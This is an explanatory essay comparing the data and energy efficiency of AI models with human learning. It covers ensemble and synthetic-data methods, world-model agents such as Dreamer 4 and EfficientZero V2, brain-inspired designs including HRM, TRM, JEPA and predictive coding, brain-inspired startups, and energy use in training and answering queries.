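The June result comes from *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026), which presents a three-part method for getting the benefits of a large ensemble without training every model from scratch.

1. **Cyclic snapshots.** The learning rate starts high, falls to 8% of its peak over two passes through the text, and then jumps back up. The researchers save a copy of the model each time it reaches the bottom. The high phase moves the model away from its last solution, so the copies differ enough to be worth combining. Two training runs of 128 passes each produced 128 models.
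2. **Chain distillation.** After the first few cycles, each new model trains partly on the text and partly on the predictions of the previous copy. The text shows only that the next word was "tea". The previous copy might give "tea" 50% and "coffee" 30%, which also tells the new model that coffee would have been a reasonable guess.
3. **Learned weighting.** The researchers set aside about 132,000 tokens that no model trains on, and use them to decide how much each model should count in the final average. A mediocre model can get a large weight if it is right where the others are wrong. When the method had to choose eight models, only two of them were among the eight best individually.

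With 256 passes in total, q0 reached a loss of 3.003. Eight models trained separately for the same number of passes reached 3.048, which q0 matched after about 56 passes. Without chain distillation, q0's loss would have been 3.028. A longer version with 960 passes and 480 models reached 2.987.

The 12.9-fold saving looks less impressive because it is measured against a weak reference model. Mandal and colleagues also trained a single model in the normal way for four passes, and its loss of 3.365 was already a 4-fold saving on the reference curve. The ensemble, the distillation and hundreds of further passes account for the remaining factor of about three.

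The result also falls far short of what a child can do with the same number of words. The longer version answered 49% of multiple-choice school science questions correctly, when guessing would get about 25%. It is roughly as good as a standard small model trained on 1.3 billion tokens, and such a model can't hold a sensible conversation.

People don't seem to get their efficiency this way either. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, hearing 100 million words 960 times would take 48 million hours, but an 18-year-old has been awake for only about 105,000 hours. Brains do replay some experiences, sometimes faster than they happened, but matching q0 would take an extraordinary amount of replay.

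### Writing more text from the same text

Computation can also produce new training material. In 2025 Zitong Yang and colleagues tried this with a method called synthetic bootstrapped pretraining. They searched a collection of text for pairs of documents on similar subjects, such as a news report about a flood and an engineer's explanation of why the dam failed. They trained a model to write the second document when given the first. Then they ran the model over the whole collection and added the documents it wrote to the training text.

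Ordinary pretraining treats each document separately, so it makes little direct use of pairs of documents that express the same idea in different ways. To write one from the other, a model has to work out what they have in common. The model that did this writing learned from the same collection of documents without help from a stronger model, although an outside model helped to find the similar pairs.

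The researchers tested the method on models with three and six billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. It worked better than repeating the text, and it produced up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much real text would have given. If each doubling of the text helps equally, that matches the improvement from about six times as much real text. Ensembles gave a similar saving, but on a much smaller collection of text. The result also fits the BabyLM experiment in which a model learned more from rewordings than from exact repeats.

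Patel describes reinforcement learning as a way of using computation to create data, since the model's successful attempts become training material. In games, this can replace human examples completely. The chess program AlphaZero learned from tens of millions of games against itself and no human games. But reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes succeeds and something can recognise a success. According to Patel, companies still need so many examples from human experts because these make the model good enough for some of its attempts to succeed.

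### Data efficiency and computing efficiency

Reports of rapid progress in AI algorithms usually refer to computing efficiency, which is easy to confuse with data efficiency. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms improve about sixfold a year, so a developer can reach the same level of ability a year later with roughly a sixth of the computation.

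That progress is in computing efficiency, which can improve without reducing the amount of data a model needs. For example, if a new chip program halves the work needed to process each token, computing efficiency doubles, but the model still needs as many tokens. Six years of that progress would multiply to more than 46,000, which is close to the lower estimates of the gap between people and models, but models might still need more data than people by then.

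Saving data can require more computation. The longer version of q0 was trained on its 100 million tokens 960 times, so it processed 96 billion tokens to match a standard model that needs 1.3 billion. It used nearly 13 times less data but processed about 75 times as many tokens. Its models were also large, and each ran ten of its layers five times for every token, which added to the computation. A few methods, such as training first on cellular automata, have saved both text and computation.

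Patel doubts that developers have made much progress on data efficiency in recent years, and thinks models have improved mainly because they train on more and better data. The Slowrun results show that developers could have greatly reduced the data they needed by using more computation, but they had little reason to do so while they could get more text cheaply.

Using 75 times as much computation to reduce the data needed 13-fold may become worthwhile if computation keeps growing faster than the supply of text. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the supply of web text grows by 3% a year, while the computation developers use for pretraining grows fourfold. If both trends continued for five years, developers would have about 1,000 times as much computation but only 16% more text.

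## What brain-inspired designs have achieved

Developers can also try to save data by copying things brains do, such as practising in imagination or replaying the day's events during sleep. This approach has worked before. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima based a network on what physiologists had found in the visual cortex of cats, and its descendants, convolutional networks, dominated image recognition for most of the 2010s. Some recent brain-inspired designs learn more than ordinary networks from the same data, mostly in games and puzzles. None has come near a person's efficiency with language, and in one well-known case the brain-like part contributed very little.

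All of these designs copy the brain only loosely. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the neuroscientist Leo Kozachkov calls artificial neural networks "huge simplifications". A designer has to guess which of the brain's features matter for learning, and may pick one that exists only because living cells are slow and short of energy.

### How to tell whether the brain-like part helped

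Suppose a laboratory adds a "sleep phase" to an image classifier, in which the network periodically stops taking in new pictures and retrains on old ones, and its accuracy rises from 70% to 75%. Before crediting the sleep phase, a reader should check that the ordinary network saw the same pictures and had the same amount of computation. If the network with the sleep phase made twice as many weight updates, the ordinary one might also have reached 75% with that many.

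The ordinary network also needs good settings for the comparison to be fair. Researchers may spend months adjusting their own design, then run the older one with the settings they find in its code. Kim and colleagues cut the data they needed by more than half just by increasing weight decay, so a new design could look twice as efficient because nobody had tuned the older one.

The last check is an ablation, which means removing the sleep phase and changing nothing else. If accuracy stays at 75%, something else caused the improvement. Few published comparisons pass all of these checks.

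### Practising inside a learned simulator

A person who has parked a car a few times can imagine turning the wheel too late and hitting the kerb. An agent with a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the results of its actions, can do something similar. The agent learns the simulator from real experience, then practises inside it without using more real experience.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, used this method to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft. A player has to gather wood, make a series of better and better pickaxes, and dig deep underground. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The agent, Dreamer 4, never touched the game during training. It learned from 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing, in three stages:

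1. The network learns to predict the next video frames from the earlier frames and the player's actions. This is the world model.
2. It learns to imitate the recorded players, and to predict which moments earn a reward, such as picking up iron.
3. It starts from a moment in a recording and acts inside the simulator, which generates the frames that would follow. Reinforcement learning makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected, with a penalty for straying too far from how people play.

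The researchers then put Dreamer 4 into 1,000 new worlds for an hour each. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of them, an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. They also fine-tuned Gemma 3, a Google model that had already learned from images and text, on the relevant parts of the same recordings, and it made an iron pickaxe in 11% of the worlds. An earlier OpenAI agent, which had learned by imitation from 270,000 hours of YouTube videos, made sticks 53% of the time and seldom got further.

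The ablation also supports the method, since without the third stage the agent succeeded less often and took longer, especially on the hardest items. The comparison with the imitators is weaker on computation, because the agent got extra training in the third stage that they did not.

The agent found only seven diamonds in 1,000 hours, whereas an experienced player takes 20 minutes to find one. It also learned from recordings that would take 159 days to watch at 16 hours a day, and the researchers prompted it with a series of intermediate goals leading to the diamond. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that an earlier version, trained without recordings, found diamonds within 100 million steps of live play, or about 1,400 hours at the game's normal speed. Its controls were simplified so that crafting took a single action.

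Dreamer 4 also needed little video with recorded key presses, and this result may matter more for data efficiency. The simulator needs key presses to learn what actions do, and most video on the web doesn't include them. When Hafner and colleagues hid the key presses for all but 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, the simulator still predicted the effects of actions nearly as well. When it had key presses only from Minecraft's ordinary landscape, it could largely predict their effects in two other regions that look completely different. An agent might therefore learn most of what it knows about the world by watching, and need only a little experience of acting. People playing inside the simulator could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or rowing a boat, compared with five in the best earlier simulator. But the simulator's memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and objects in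 the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

### Two hours of Atari

In *EfficientZero V2*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested a program with a world model on 26 Atari games, limiting it to 100,000 decisions per game, or about two hours of play. The human tester whose scores are the usual Atari baseline also practiced each game for roughly two hours, but already had a lifetime of prior knowledge.

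The program turns the screen into a compact internal description and predicts how each action would change that description and what reward would follow. Before acting, it uses this simulator to test several sequences of actions and explores the promising ones further. It also returns to old experiences and recalculates which actions would have been best, using its improved simulator and skills. This simulation and reuse can provide much more than two hours of training from two hours of play.

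The researchers scaled each score so that random play scored 0 and the human tester scored 1. The program's mean score was 2.43 and its median was 1.29. The table shows a selection of games.

| Game | Human score | EfficientZero V2 | On the scale where the human is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 30.5 | 400.1 | 13.8 |
| Demon Attack | 1,971 | 22,774 | 12.4 |
| Asterix | 8,503 | 61,810 | 7.4 |
| Pong | 14.6 | 20.8 | 1.2 |
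| Ms. Pac-Man | 6,952 | 2,251 | 0.3 |
| Seaquest | 42,055 | 1,974 | 0.05 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 99.8 | 0.001 |
| Freeway | 29.6 | 0 | 0 |

The first three games contribute more than half of the total used to calculate the average, which would be about 1.3 without them. The program did worse than the human in 11 of the 26 games. In Freeway, the player scores only when a chicken gets across a busy road. A person who sees the chicken and the road knows what to do, but a program that starts with random moves may never get across, and so never learn that crossing scores points. Private Eye has the same difficulty on a larger scale, since the player has to find clues and take them to the right places.

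Programs can overcome this with a reward for novelty, which makes them explore. In 2020 Google DeepMind's Agent57 used such rewards to beat the human benchmark on all 57 standard Atari games, but the game that took longest required 78 billion frames, or about 40 years of continuous play.

The world model seems to explain only part of the result, judging by the other scores Wang and colleagues list for the same amount of play. MuZero, which also plans with a learned simulator, averaged just 0.56. The original EfficientZero averaged 1.95. It improved on MuZero's design mainly by training the simulator to match the descriptions of the screens that actually came next. BBF, a well-tuned system that doesn't plan ahead, reached 2.25 with a larger network and more training on stored experience. EfficientZero V2's lead over BBF is small on the average but larger on the median, where BBF scored 0.92.

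### Replay in sleep, and whether imagined practice counts

EfficientZero V2 and BBF both train repeatedly on stored experience, as brains may do during sleep. In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind tested this technique, called replay, in DQN, a program that trained on random samples of its recent experience. Without replay, its score at Breakout fell from 317 to 10. Consecutive frames of a game look much alike, so a network that trains on them in order keeps adjusting to the last few seconds and forgets what it learned earlier.

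Mnih and colleagues compared this replay with activity in the hippocampus, a brain region that helps form memories. As a rat runs through a maze, cells in its hippocampus fire in an order that follows its route. During later sleep, the same cells fire in the same order, up to about 20 times faster. In 2009, Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues did something close to an ablation of this process in rats. While the rats rested after training, the researchers used brief electrical pulses to interrupt the bursts of activity in which most replay happens. These rats took longer to learn where to find food than rats that received the pulses at other moments.

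However, a person can't fit much replay into one night. Even eight hours of uninterrupted replay at 20 times normal speed would cover a 16-hour day only ten times, compared with q0's 960 passes. Real replay takes up only a small part of the night.

Byrnes's more basic objection is that practice inside a simulator is still practice. AlphaZero played about 40 million games against itself. Even if someone showed that it needed only 100 of them to learn the rules and could have simulated the rest internally, Byrnes would still consider the 40 million games an important fact about how it learns. A person who plays chess in their head is also ignoring their surroundings, so imagined practice replaces other experience instead of adding to it. One reader suggested that people might run very fast unconscious simulations, but Byrnes does not find this plausible.

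The objection is right about how much practice the programs get. If EfficientZero V2 imagined 16 steps before each of its 100,000 decisions, it would imagine 1.6 million steps, or 32 hours of play, not counting what it learns from old experience. A developer with little data and plenty of computers can ignore those hours, but they matter for a claim that the program learns the way a person does, because a person who plays for two hours gets two hours of practice plus whatever they can imagine in that time.

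Language models rarely train inside a learned simulator. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, their reinforcement learning updates the model from real attempts and has no world model to plan in, which leaves room for improvement. A reader replied that training without one often makes sense. A programming task already comes with a perfect simulator, the computer that runs the program, and running the program takes less compute than predicting the result with a huge network. A learned simulator should help most where real attempts are slow or dangerous, as in robotics. But Waymo and Tesla already train their driving systems inside learned simulators, and both still use enormous amounts of driving data.

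### Small networks that run in loops

Signals in the brain travel in loops. Visual areas send signals forward to areas concerned with objects and plans, and receive at least as many back. A standard transformer passes each token through its layers once, so a hard problem gets no more steps per token than an easy one. Reasoning models add steps by writing out intermediate text, while recurrent networks do so by feeding their output back into themselves.

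In June 2025 Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient Intelligence published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million parameters. It has a fast module and a slow one, modelled on the brain's fast and slow rhythms. The fast module works on the details for several steps, then the slow module updates the overall plan and the fast module starts again from there. The network can go over its answer up to 16 times. Training corrects it after every round, so it learns to improve an imperfect answer.

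HRM was not pretrained on text. It solved 55% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles after training on 1,000 examples, while a network of the same size that answered in one pass solved none. It scored 40.3% on the first version of the ARC puzzles, higher than some large language models of the time. Many readers took these results as proof that a brain-like hierarchy could replace huge amounts of data.

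In August 2025 ARC Prize tested HRM on hidden puzzles, where it scored 32%, and then measured how much parts of its design contributed. Replacing the two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size lowered the score on the public puzzles by only about three points. Training with repeated correction of the answer had a much larger effect, roughly doubling accuracy from 19% to 39%.

The analysis also found that HRM learned little from other puzzles. It scored 31% when trained only on the worked examples from the 400 test puzzles, along with many rotated and recoloured copies, and 41% when hundreds of other puzzles were added. Most of its success therefore came from training on the test's own examples, much as in test-time training. This technique is useful, but a network that has to retrain for every new set of puzzles does not learn quickly in the way a person does.

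Two months later Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, dropped the hierarchy in the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has a single two-layer network. The model keeps a current answer and working notes. The network updates the notes six times, uses them to revise the answer, and then repeats both steps.

| Network | Parameters | Hard Sudoku | Hard mazes | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
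| One pass, no loops | 27 million | 0% | 0% | 21.0% | 0% |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | 5–7 million | 87.4% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |

All three networks trained on similarly small sets of puzzles, so the table is good evidence that loops help with this kind of problem. It is also evidence that the hierarchy doesn't help, since removing it and shrinking the network improved every score. TRM did slightly worse on ARC Prize's hidden puzzles than in the table, scoring 40% and 6.2% on the two ARC tests. These networks solve only the type of puzzle they trained on, and the leading language models have since scored above 95% on both tests.

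### Looped language models

Developers have used loops in much larger networks too. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a family of models called Ouro, which send each token through the same stack of layers up to four times. The models learn to stop early on easy tokens. The versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters matched other developers' models with up to 12 billion on many tests.

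Zhu and colleagues traced the advantage to better use of knowledge, with no increase in storage capacity. Suppose a model has learned who directed a film and, from another document, where that director was born. To say where the film's director was born, it has to recall the director's name and then use it to find the birthplace. A second pass through the layers gives it another chance to do this.

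Ouro mostly saves memory, because using 2.6 billion parameters four times takes about as much arithmetic as using 10 billion once. It doesn't mainly save data either, since its models trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, 38,500 times Patel's figure for a person. The Slowrun contest gives better evidence about data. The record that introduced reused layers there raised the data saving from 8-fold to 10-fold, a small gain compared with the gap between people and models.

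### Predicting a description instead of the picture

When you watch a tree in the wind, you can predict that it will stay where it is, but not how each leaf will move. A network that has to predict every pixel uses much of its capacity to model how the leaves move. Yann LeCun, who formerly led AI research at Meta, argues that people and animals predict at a more abstract level and that machines should do the same.

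LeCun's design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns the visible part of a picture into a list of numbers that describes it. A second network uses this list to predict the description of a hidden part. Training reduces the difference between the predicted description and the one an encoder produces when given the hidden part. The encoder could make every prediction correct by describing everything with the same numbers, but the predictions would then be useless. JEPA models usually prevent this by having a second copy of the encoder, which changes more slowly than the first, describe the hidden part.

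The best matched test comes from Mahmoud Assran and colleagues, who trained an image version in 2023 on the 1.3 million pictures of the ImageNet collection. They then froze the encoder and trained a simple classifier on its descriptions. With an encoder trained for 300 passes through the data, the classifier labelled 79.3% of new pictures correctly. A network of the same size that had learned to fill in missing pixels reached 77.2% after 1,600 passes. When the classifier had labels for just 1% of the pictures, changing the design to predict pixels reduced accuracy from 66.9% to 40.7%, so much of its accuracy depended on predicting abstract descriptions.

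A version of JEPA for video seems to learn some basic physics. In 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues showed models pairs of clips, one possible and one impossible. In an impossible clip, for example, an object might vanish behind a screen. JEPA models made larger prediction errors on the impossible clips, while models that predict pixels did little better than chance at telling the two apart. Even a JEPA model trained on a week of video scored above chance. This bears on the dispute over whether infants need innate "core knowledge" of objects, because nobody had built such knowledge into the model.

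The largest published test is V-JEPA 2, also from 2025, which has about a billion parameters and trained on more than a million hours of video. Its developers then trained it on 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. In laboratories that were not in the training data, a robot arm could use the model to plan how to pick up a cup and put it elsewhere, and succeeded in roughly 80% of attempts. This is impressively little robot data, but a person would need around 170 years of waking life to watch the video used in the earlier training.

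Predicting abstract descriptions isn't always better than reconstructing images. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* reports that the earlier version of Dreamer relied more on reconstructing what it saw than on rewards to learn. In Minecraft, a few pixels can distinguish a diamond from stone, and a description that leaves out unpredictable detail might omit them.

### Learning from local signals

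Nearly all modern networks learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from an error, layer by layer, to calculate how much each weight contributed to it, and then changes all the weights. Changes at a synapse probably depend on less information, such as how active the cells on either side of it are. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a connection grows stronger when one cell repeatedly helps to make another fire.

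The Dragon Hatchling, a language model that the company Pathway published in 2025, uses Hebb's idea. It consists of many simple, connected units. As it reads, it strengthens the connections between units that are active one after the other, and these temporary changes serve as its memory of the text. If a story mentions a lighthouse and then a storm, the stronger connection makes "storm" easier to recall when the lighthouse comes up again. Only about 5% of the units are active at any time, which makes it easier to see what each one does.

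Pathway compared the Dragon Hatchling with a GPT-2-type transformer on language modelling and translation. The two did about equally well when trained on the same data, at sizes from 10 million to a billion parameters, the largest tested. A more brain-like design therefore need not be worse, but matching a transformer on the same data gives no reason to expect a large saving in data. Pathway also trained the model's permanent weights with ordinary backpropagation, so the study didn't test whether Hebb's rule can replace it.

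Predictive coding replaces backpropagation. Each layer predicts the activity of the next, and neighbouring cells can compute the difference between prediction and activity from local signals. During training, the network is given an example and its correct answer, and its activity settles into a pattern that fits both. The weights then change to make that pattern more likely next time.

In 2024 Yuhang Song and colleagues explained why predictive coding might let a network learn from less data, using the example of a bear fishing in a river. When the bear sees the river, it expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it has an injured ear and hears nothing. Backpropagation weakens the connections that produced the mistaken expectation of sound, but some of them also support the expectation of salmon, so the bear now expects both less. In predictive coding, the network's activity settles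 before any weights change, and the network can adjust other connections to preserve the expectation of salmon. New learning therefore interferes less with old learning. In small networks, they found that predictive coding learned better than backpropagation when examples came one at a time, when there were few of them, and when the task kept changing.

This is the best evidence that a brain-like learning rule could save data, but the networks and image collections were tiny. Other researchers have found that predictive coding matches backpropagation in shallow image networks but falls behind in deeper ones. In 2025 Francesco Innocenti and colleagues trained networks with 128 layers, though only on simple tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. Predictive coding networks also take many steps to settle on each example, so training them needs more computation on ordinary chips.

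### Models of cortical columns

The cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, has a similar structure nearly everywhere. Jeff Hawkins, who founded the research company Numenta, believes the cortex consists of many thousands of columns that each learn complete models of objects. The Thousand Brains Project, a non-profit that grew out of Numenta, builds software based on this theory.

Monty, a brain-inspired system, explores an object much as a person might explore a cup with one finger. A sensor moves over the surface and detects features and their locations, such as a sharp curve at the rim. A learning module stores these features at their positions on the object. To recognise an object later, Monty keeps a list of the objects and orientations that fit the sensor data so far, and moves the sensor to where the remaining candidates differ most. Several modules can explore at once and vote on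 which object it is.

In 2025 Niels Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty on 77 simulated household objects. Monty learned new objects quickly without forgetting earlier ones, while an image transformer lost much of what it had learned when it was trained on the objects one after another. Monty also needed far less computation. The comparison is uneven, because Monty starts with a built-in representation of three-dimensional space and is given the exact position of its sensor, whereas the transformer has to work out shape from flat pictures. As with EMPA, Monty's speed shows how much a good prior helps in a domain where people can write the prior down. The test covered a very small set of objects, and nobody has shown how to extend Monty from household objects to language.

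### Whether the brain has a better learning rule

Backpropagation needs several things that the brain probably lacks. It sends errors back through connections that mirror the forward ones, but a synapse carries signals mainly in one direction. It also needs separate forward and backward phases, and synchronized updates across many layers. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* therefore argues that the brain uses some other rule, but probably not a better one. The brain's rule had to evolve for cells that are noisy and slow and receive information only from their neighbours. Graphics cards have none of these limits, so a rule adapted to them is unlikely to have an advantage on that hardware.

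Matched tests mostly support this. In 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues trained the same network on ImageNet with several learning rules. Backpropagation classified about 29% of pictures correctly. Feedback alignment, which sends errors back through fixed random connections that don't have to mirror the forward ones, got 7%, and versions of a third method got less than 2%. Newer alternatives do better, but none has replaced backpropagation in a leading model. Researchers have also spent more than a decade looking for better ways to use the errors that backpropagation calculates. Adam, a method from 2014, is still common, and newer ones such as Muon have brought modest improvements.

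People who expect better designs see the brain as proof that a physical system can learn a language from 200 million words or fewer. Aidan Smith, a co-founder of the startup Flapping Airplanes who used to work at the brain-implant company Neuralink, takes this view. Byrnes goes further and guesses that the right algorithm could reach human-level intelligence, at human speed, on a single gaming graphics card, even when training from scratch.

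The brain proves that data-efficient learning is possible, but it doesn't show which part is responsible. Priors, innate rewards and the choice of what to look at may all contribute, and a designer who copied only the synapse's learning rule could miss all of them. Byrnes doesn't attribute the difference mainly to the learning rule either, and thinks the missing piece is an undiscovered kind of reinforcement learning with a world model. Today's local learning rules are people's guesses about the brain, so their failures are weak evidence against that idea. They are better evidence that copying the parts neuroscientists currently understand won't be enough.

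### Flapping Airplanes and Flourish

Flapping Airplanes, which Smith founded in late 2025 with the brothers Ben and Asher Spector, has raised $180 million from investors at a valuation of $1.5 billion, according to Harvard Statistics' *Asher Spector Featured in the Wall Street Journal* (2026). The company estimates that people are 100,000 to a million times more data-efficient than current models. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports that the company wants to develop new loss functions and may abandon gradient descent, the step-by-step method of reducing the loss that nearly all current training uses. The company's name refers to borrowing ideas from the brain without trying to copy it, as an airplane might borrow from birds.

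In October 2026 the company raised another $1 billion, at four times its January valuation. *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company still had no product. By then it also aimed to get more work out of each chip, and it was writing its own version of the software that runs Nvidia's graphics cards. Asher Spector said that 10% more performance per chip would be very valuable. Improving chip performance is a more ordinary goal than a millionfold saving in data, and the company could reach it without learning anything new about brains.

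Flourish draws more directly on neuroscience. Its founder, Thomas Reardon, helped create Internet Explorer and later became a neuroscientist. The company raised $500 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $2.5 billion, with about a fifth of the money coming from Jeff Bezos, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). It hopes that neuroscientists and AI researchers can together find what Slashdot's *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain's 'Core Algorithm'* calls the brain's "core algorithm", and use it to build models that need a tiny fraction of today's computation. There may be no single algorithm to find. The cortex looks similar throughout, which encourages the idea that there is one, but people also need the hippocampus and the cerebellum, which are built quite differently.

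Neither company is known to have published a data-efficiency result that outsiders could compare with BBF or a well-tuned transformer. Even a small experiment could be convincing. If a new design learned as much from 100 million words as an ordinary model learns from 10 billion, using a similar amount of computation, it would beat every entry in the BabyLM and Slowrun contests, and other laboratories could check the result within weeks.

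## Comparing the energy used by brains and datacenters

A watt is a rate of energy use, and a watt-hour (Wh) is the energy used in one hour at a rate of one watt. According to *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, an adult brain needs about 400 kilocalories a day, which is roughly 20 watts, or 20 Wh every hour. Larger amounts of energy are measured in kilowatt-hours (kWh), megawatt-hours (MWh), gigawatt-hours (GWh) and terawatt-hours (TWh), each a thousand times the one before.

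A brain draws 20 watts and a datacenter draws megawatts, but a datacenter can serve millions of people at once. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) estimates that the world's AI computers drew tens of gigawatts in mid-2026, when ChatGPT alone had roughly a billion weekly users. Twenty gigawatts divided among a billion people is 20 watts each, the same as a brain, but the match is a coincidence. That power also trains new models and serves other companies' customers, and most people use a chatbot for only a small part of the day, while their brain runs all the time.

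*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency estimate that datacenters of all kinds used 415 TWh in 2024, an average of 47 gigawatts. The world's eight billion brains run at about 160 gigawatts. Asianet Newsable reported in November 2026 that the agency now expects datacenters to use 1,000 TWh a year by 2030, or 114 gigawatts. Comparing efficiency, however, requires measuring the energy brains and machines use to do the same thing, such as learning, answering a question or carrying out a basic operation.

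### Energy used to learn

Over 18 years, a brain at 20 watts uses about 3.2 MWh, and a whole body at 100 watts uses about 16 MWh. Children's brains use more energy than adults'. *Glucose metabolism impairment as a hallmark of progressive myoclonus epilepsies* reports that the brain uses glucose at twice the adult rate from age three or four until nine, although its oxygen use at six is only 25% higher than a young adult's. Doubling the brain's power for six years would raise its total to 4.2 MWh, which makes little difference to the comparison with datacenters.

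Meta documented the training of Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, unusually well. It reported 30.84 million hours of work by Nvidia H100 chips, each rated at 700 watts, so the chips would have used 21.6 GWh at full power. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used about 310 GWh. It multiplied 246 million chip-hours by 700 watts, then by 2.03 to include the other hardware, 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and 0.75 because the average draw is below the maximum. The same factors give 39 GWh for Llama. Epoch warns that its chip-hour figure for Grok 4 relies on vague public statements by xAI.

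For models from 2026, the best guide to training energy is the amount of computation. Ostrovsky puts recent training runs at around 10²⁶ operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer operations than that. Llama took about 3.8 × 10²⁵. At Llama's efficiency, 10²⁶ operations would use about 100 GWh, and newer chips would use less.

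| Model | Training energy | Number of brains that could run on it for 18 years | Number of whole bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 39 GWh | 12,000 | 2,500 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 310 GWh | 98,000 | 20,000 |
| A 2026 model trained with 10²⁶ operations | about 100 GWh | 32,000 | 6,300 |

Llama used much more energy in total than a person's brain because it trained on about 78,000 times as much text, not because it used more energy on each word. Its training took about 9 joules per token over about 15.6 trillion tokens (a joule is one watt for one second). A person who takes in 200 million words over 18 years uses 57 joules of brain energy per word. Much of that energy goes to seeing, moving and other brain functions, but even if only a sixth of it went to language, the person and the model would use about the same amount of energy per word or token.

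### Sharing the training, and counting what it leaves out

A developer trains a model once and can then copy it for every user, whereas each person has to learn separately. If 98,000 people shared the energy used to train Grok 4, each person's share would equal the energy a brain uses in 18 years. The share shrinks in proportion as the number of users grows.

| Users sharing Grok 4's training energy | Energy per user | How long a brain could run on it |
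|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 310 kWh | 21 months |
| 100 million | 3.1 kWh | 6½ days |
| 1 billion | 0.31 kWh | 16 hours |

This is the right way to calculate how much energy a service uses per person. It doesn't make the model a more efficient learner, because the training run uses 310 GWh however many people use the model. Developers also replace models within months, while a person can use an education for 40 years.

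Developing a model takes more energy than its final training run alone. Ostrovsky reports that at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took less than a quarter of the computation used for research and development. The rest went to experiments, abandoned approaches and unreleased models. If the final run's share was similar at xAI, developing Grok 4 took more than 1,200 GWh.

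Raising a person also takes energy that never passes through their body, such as the energy used to heat homes and schools and to grow food. Epoch's figures for the United States imply that the country uses 81 MWh of energy a year per person for all purposes, or about 1,460 MWh over 18 years. Grok 4's final run used only as much energy as about 210 American childhoods by this measure. The comparison favors Grok 4, because the national figure includes every factory and airline. It also counts the energy in fuel, and gas-fired power plants typically burn about two units of that energy for each unit of electricity they produce. Still, including the energy used around a person lowers the ratio from 98,000 to a few hundred.

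### Altman's comparison with raising a person

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar argument at an event in New Delhi on 20 February 2026 (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak*, 2026). According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage* (2026), Altman said that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human", citing 20 years of life and all the food eaten in that time. He also counted the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived.

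A human body running at 100 watts uses 17.5 MWh of food energy in twenty years, and training Grok 4 used nearly 18,000 times as much. The human total would be larger if it included the energy used by the 100 billion people who lived during our evolution. But those people are also the ancestors of everyone who designed ChatGPT and wrote the text it learned from, so their energy should count towards the model's training if it counts towards a person's education.

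Many of the replies were about the wording more than the energy. Sridhar Vembu, a founder of the software company Zoho, objected to equating a technology with a human being. An essay published on Kritik Bakis, *Sam Altman Is Losing His Grip on Humanity* (2026), noted that a week earlier Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had likened training models to human evolution and everyday learning. TweakTown's *OpenAI boss says AI is energy efficient* questioned the point of using more energy than a small city to train a model if a person can do the same task in minutes. Training a model to do the task once would be pointless, but the model may do it billions of times.

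Altman also argued that the fair comparison counts only the energy an AI model and a person each use to answer a question, not the energy used to learn. By that measure, he said, "probably, AI has already caught up". Published figures support this for short answers.

### Energy used to answer a question

In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), Elsworth, Huang and colleagues measured 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt to Google's Gemini app. This covers the AI chips, the rest of each server, idle machines kept ready for busy periods, and cooling, but not training. Counting only the active AI chips would have given 0.10 Wh. Altman has given 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query without explaining the method. In *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues calculate a median of 0.31 Wh for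 large models in efficient datacenters. Ostrovsky's figure of 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot includes a share of the energy used to develop the model.

Bahi collected 134 estimates of this kind and adjusted them to all cover the same parts of the system. The last column of the table shows the results divided by 20 watts.

| Task | Typical energy | Range | How long a brain could run on it |
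|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 0.16–0.99 Wh | 1 minute |
| Answer from a reasoning model | 4.7 Wh | 1.1–34 Wh | 14 minutes |
| One task given to a coding agent | 150 Wh | 60–290 Wh | 7½ hours |
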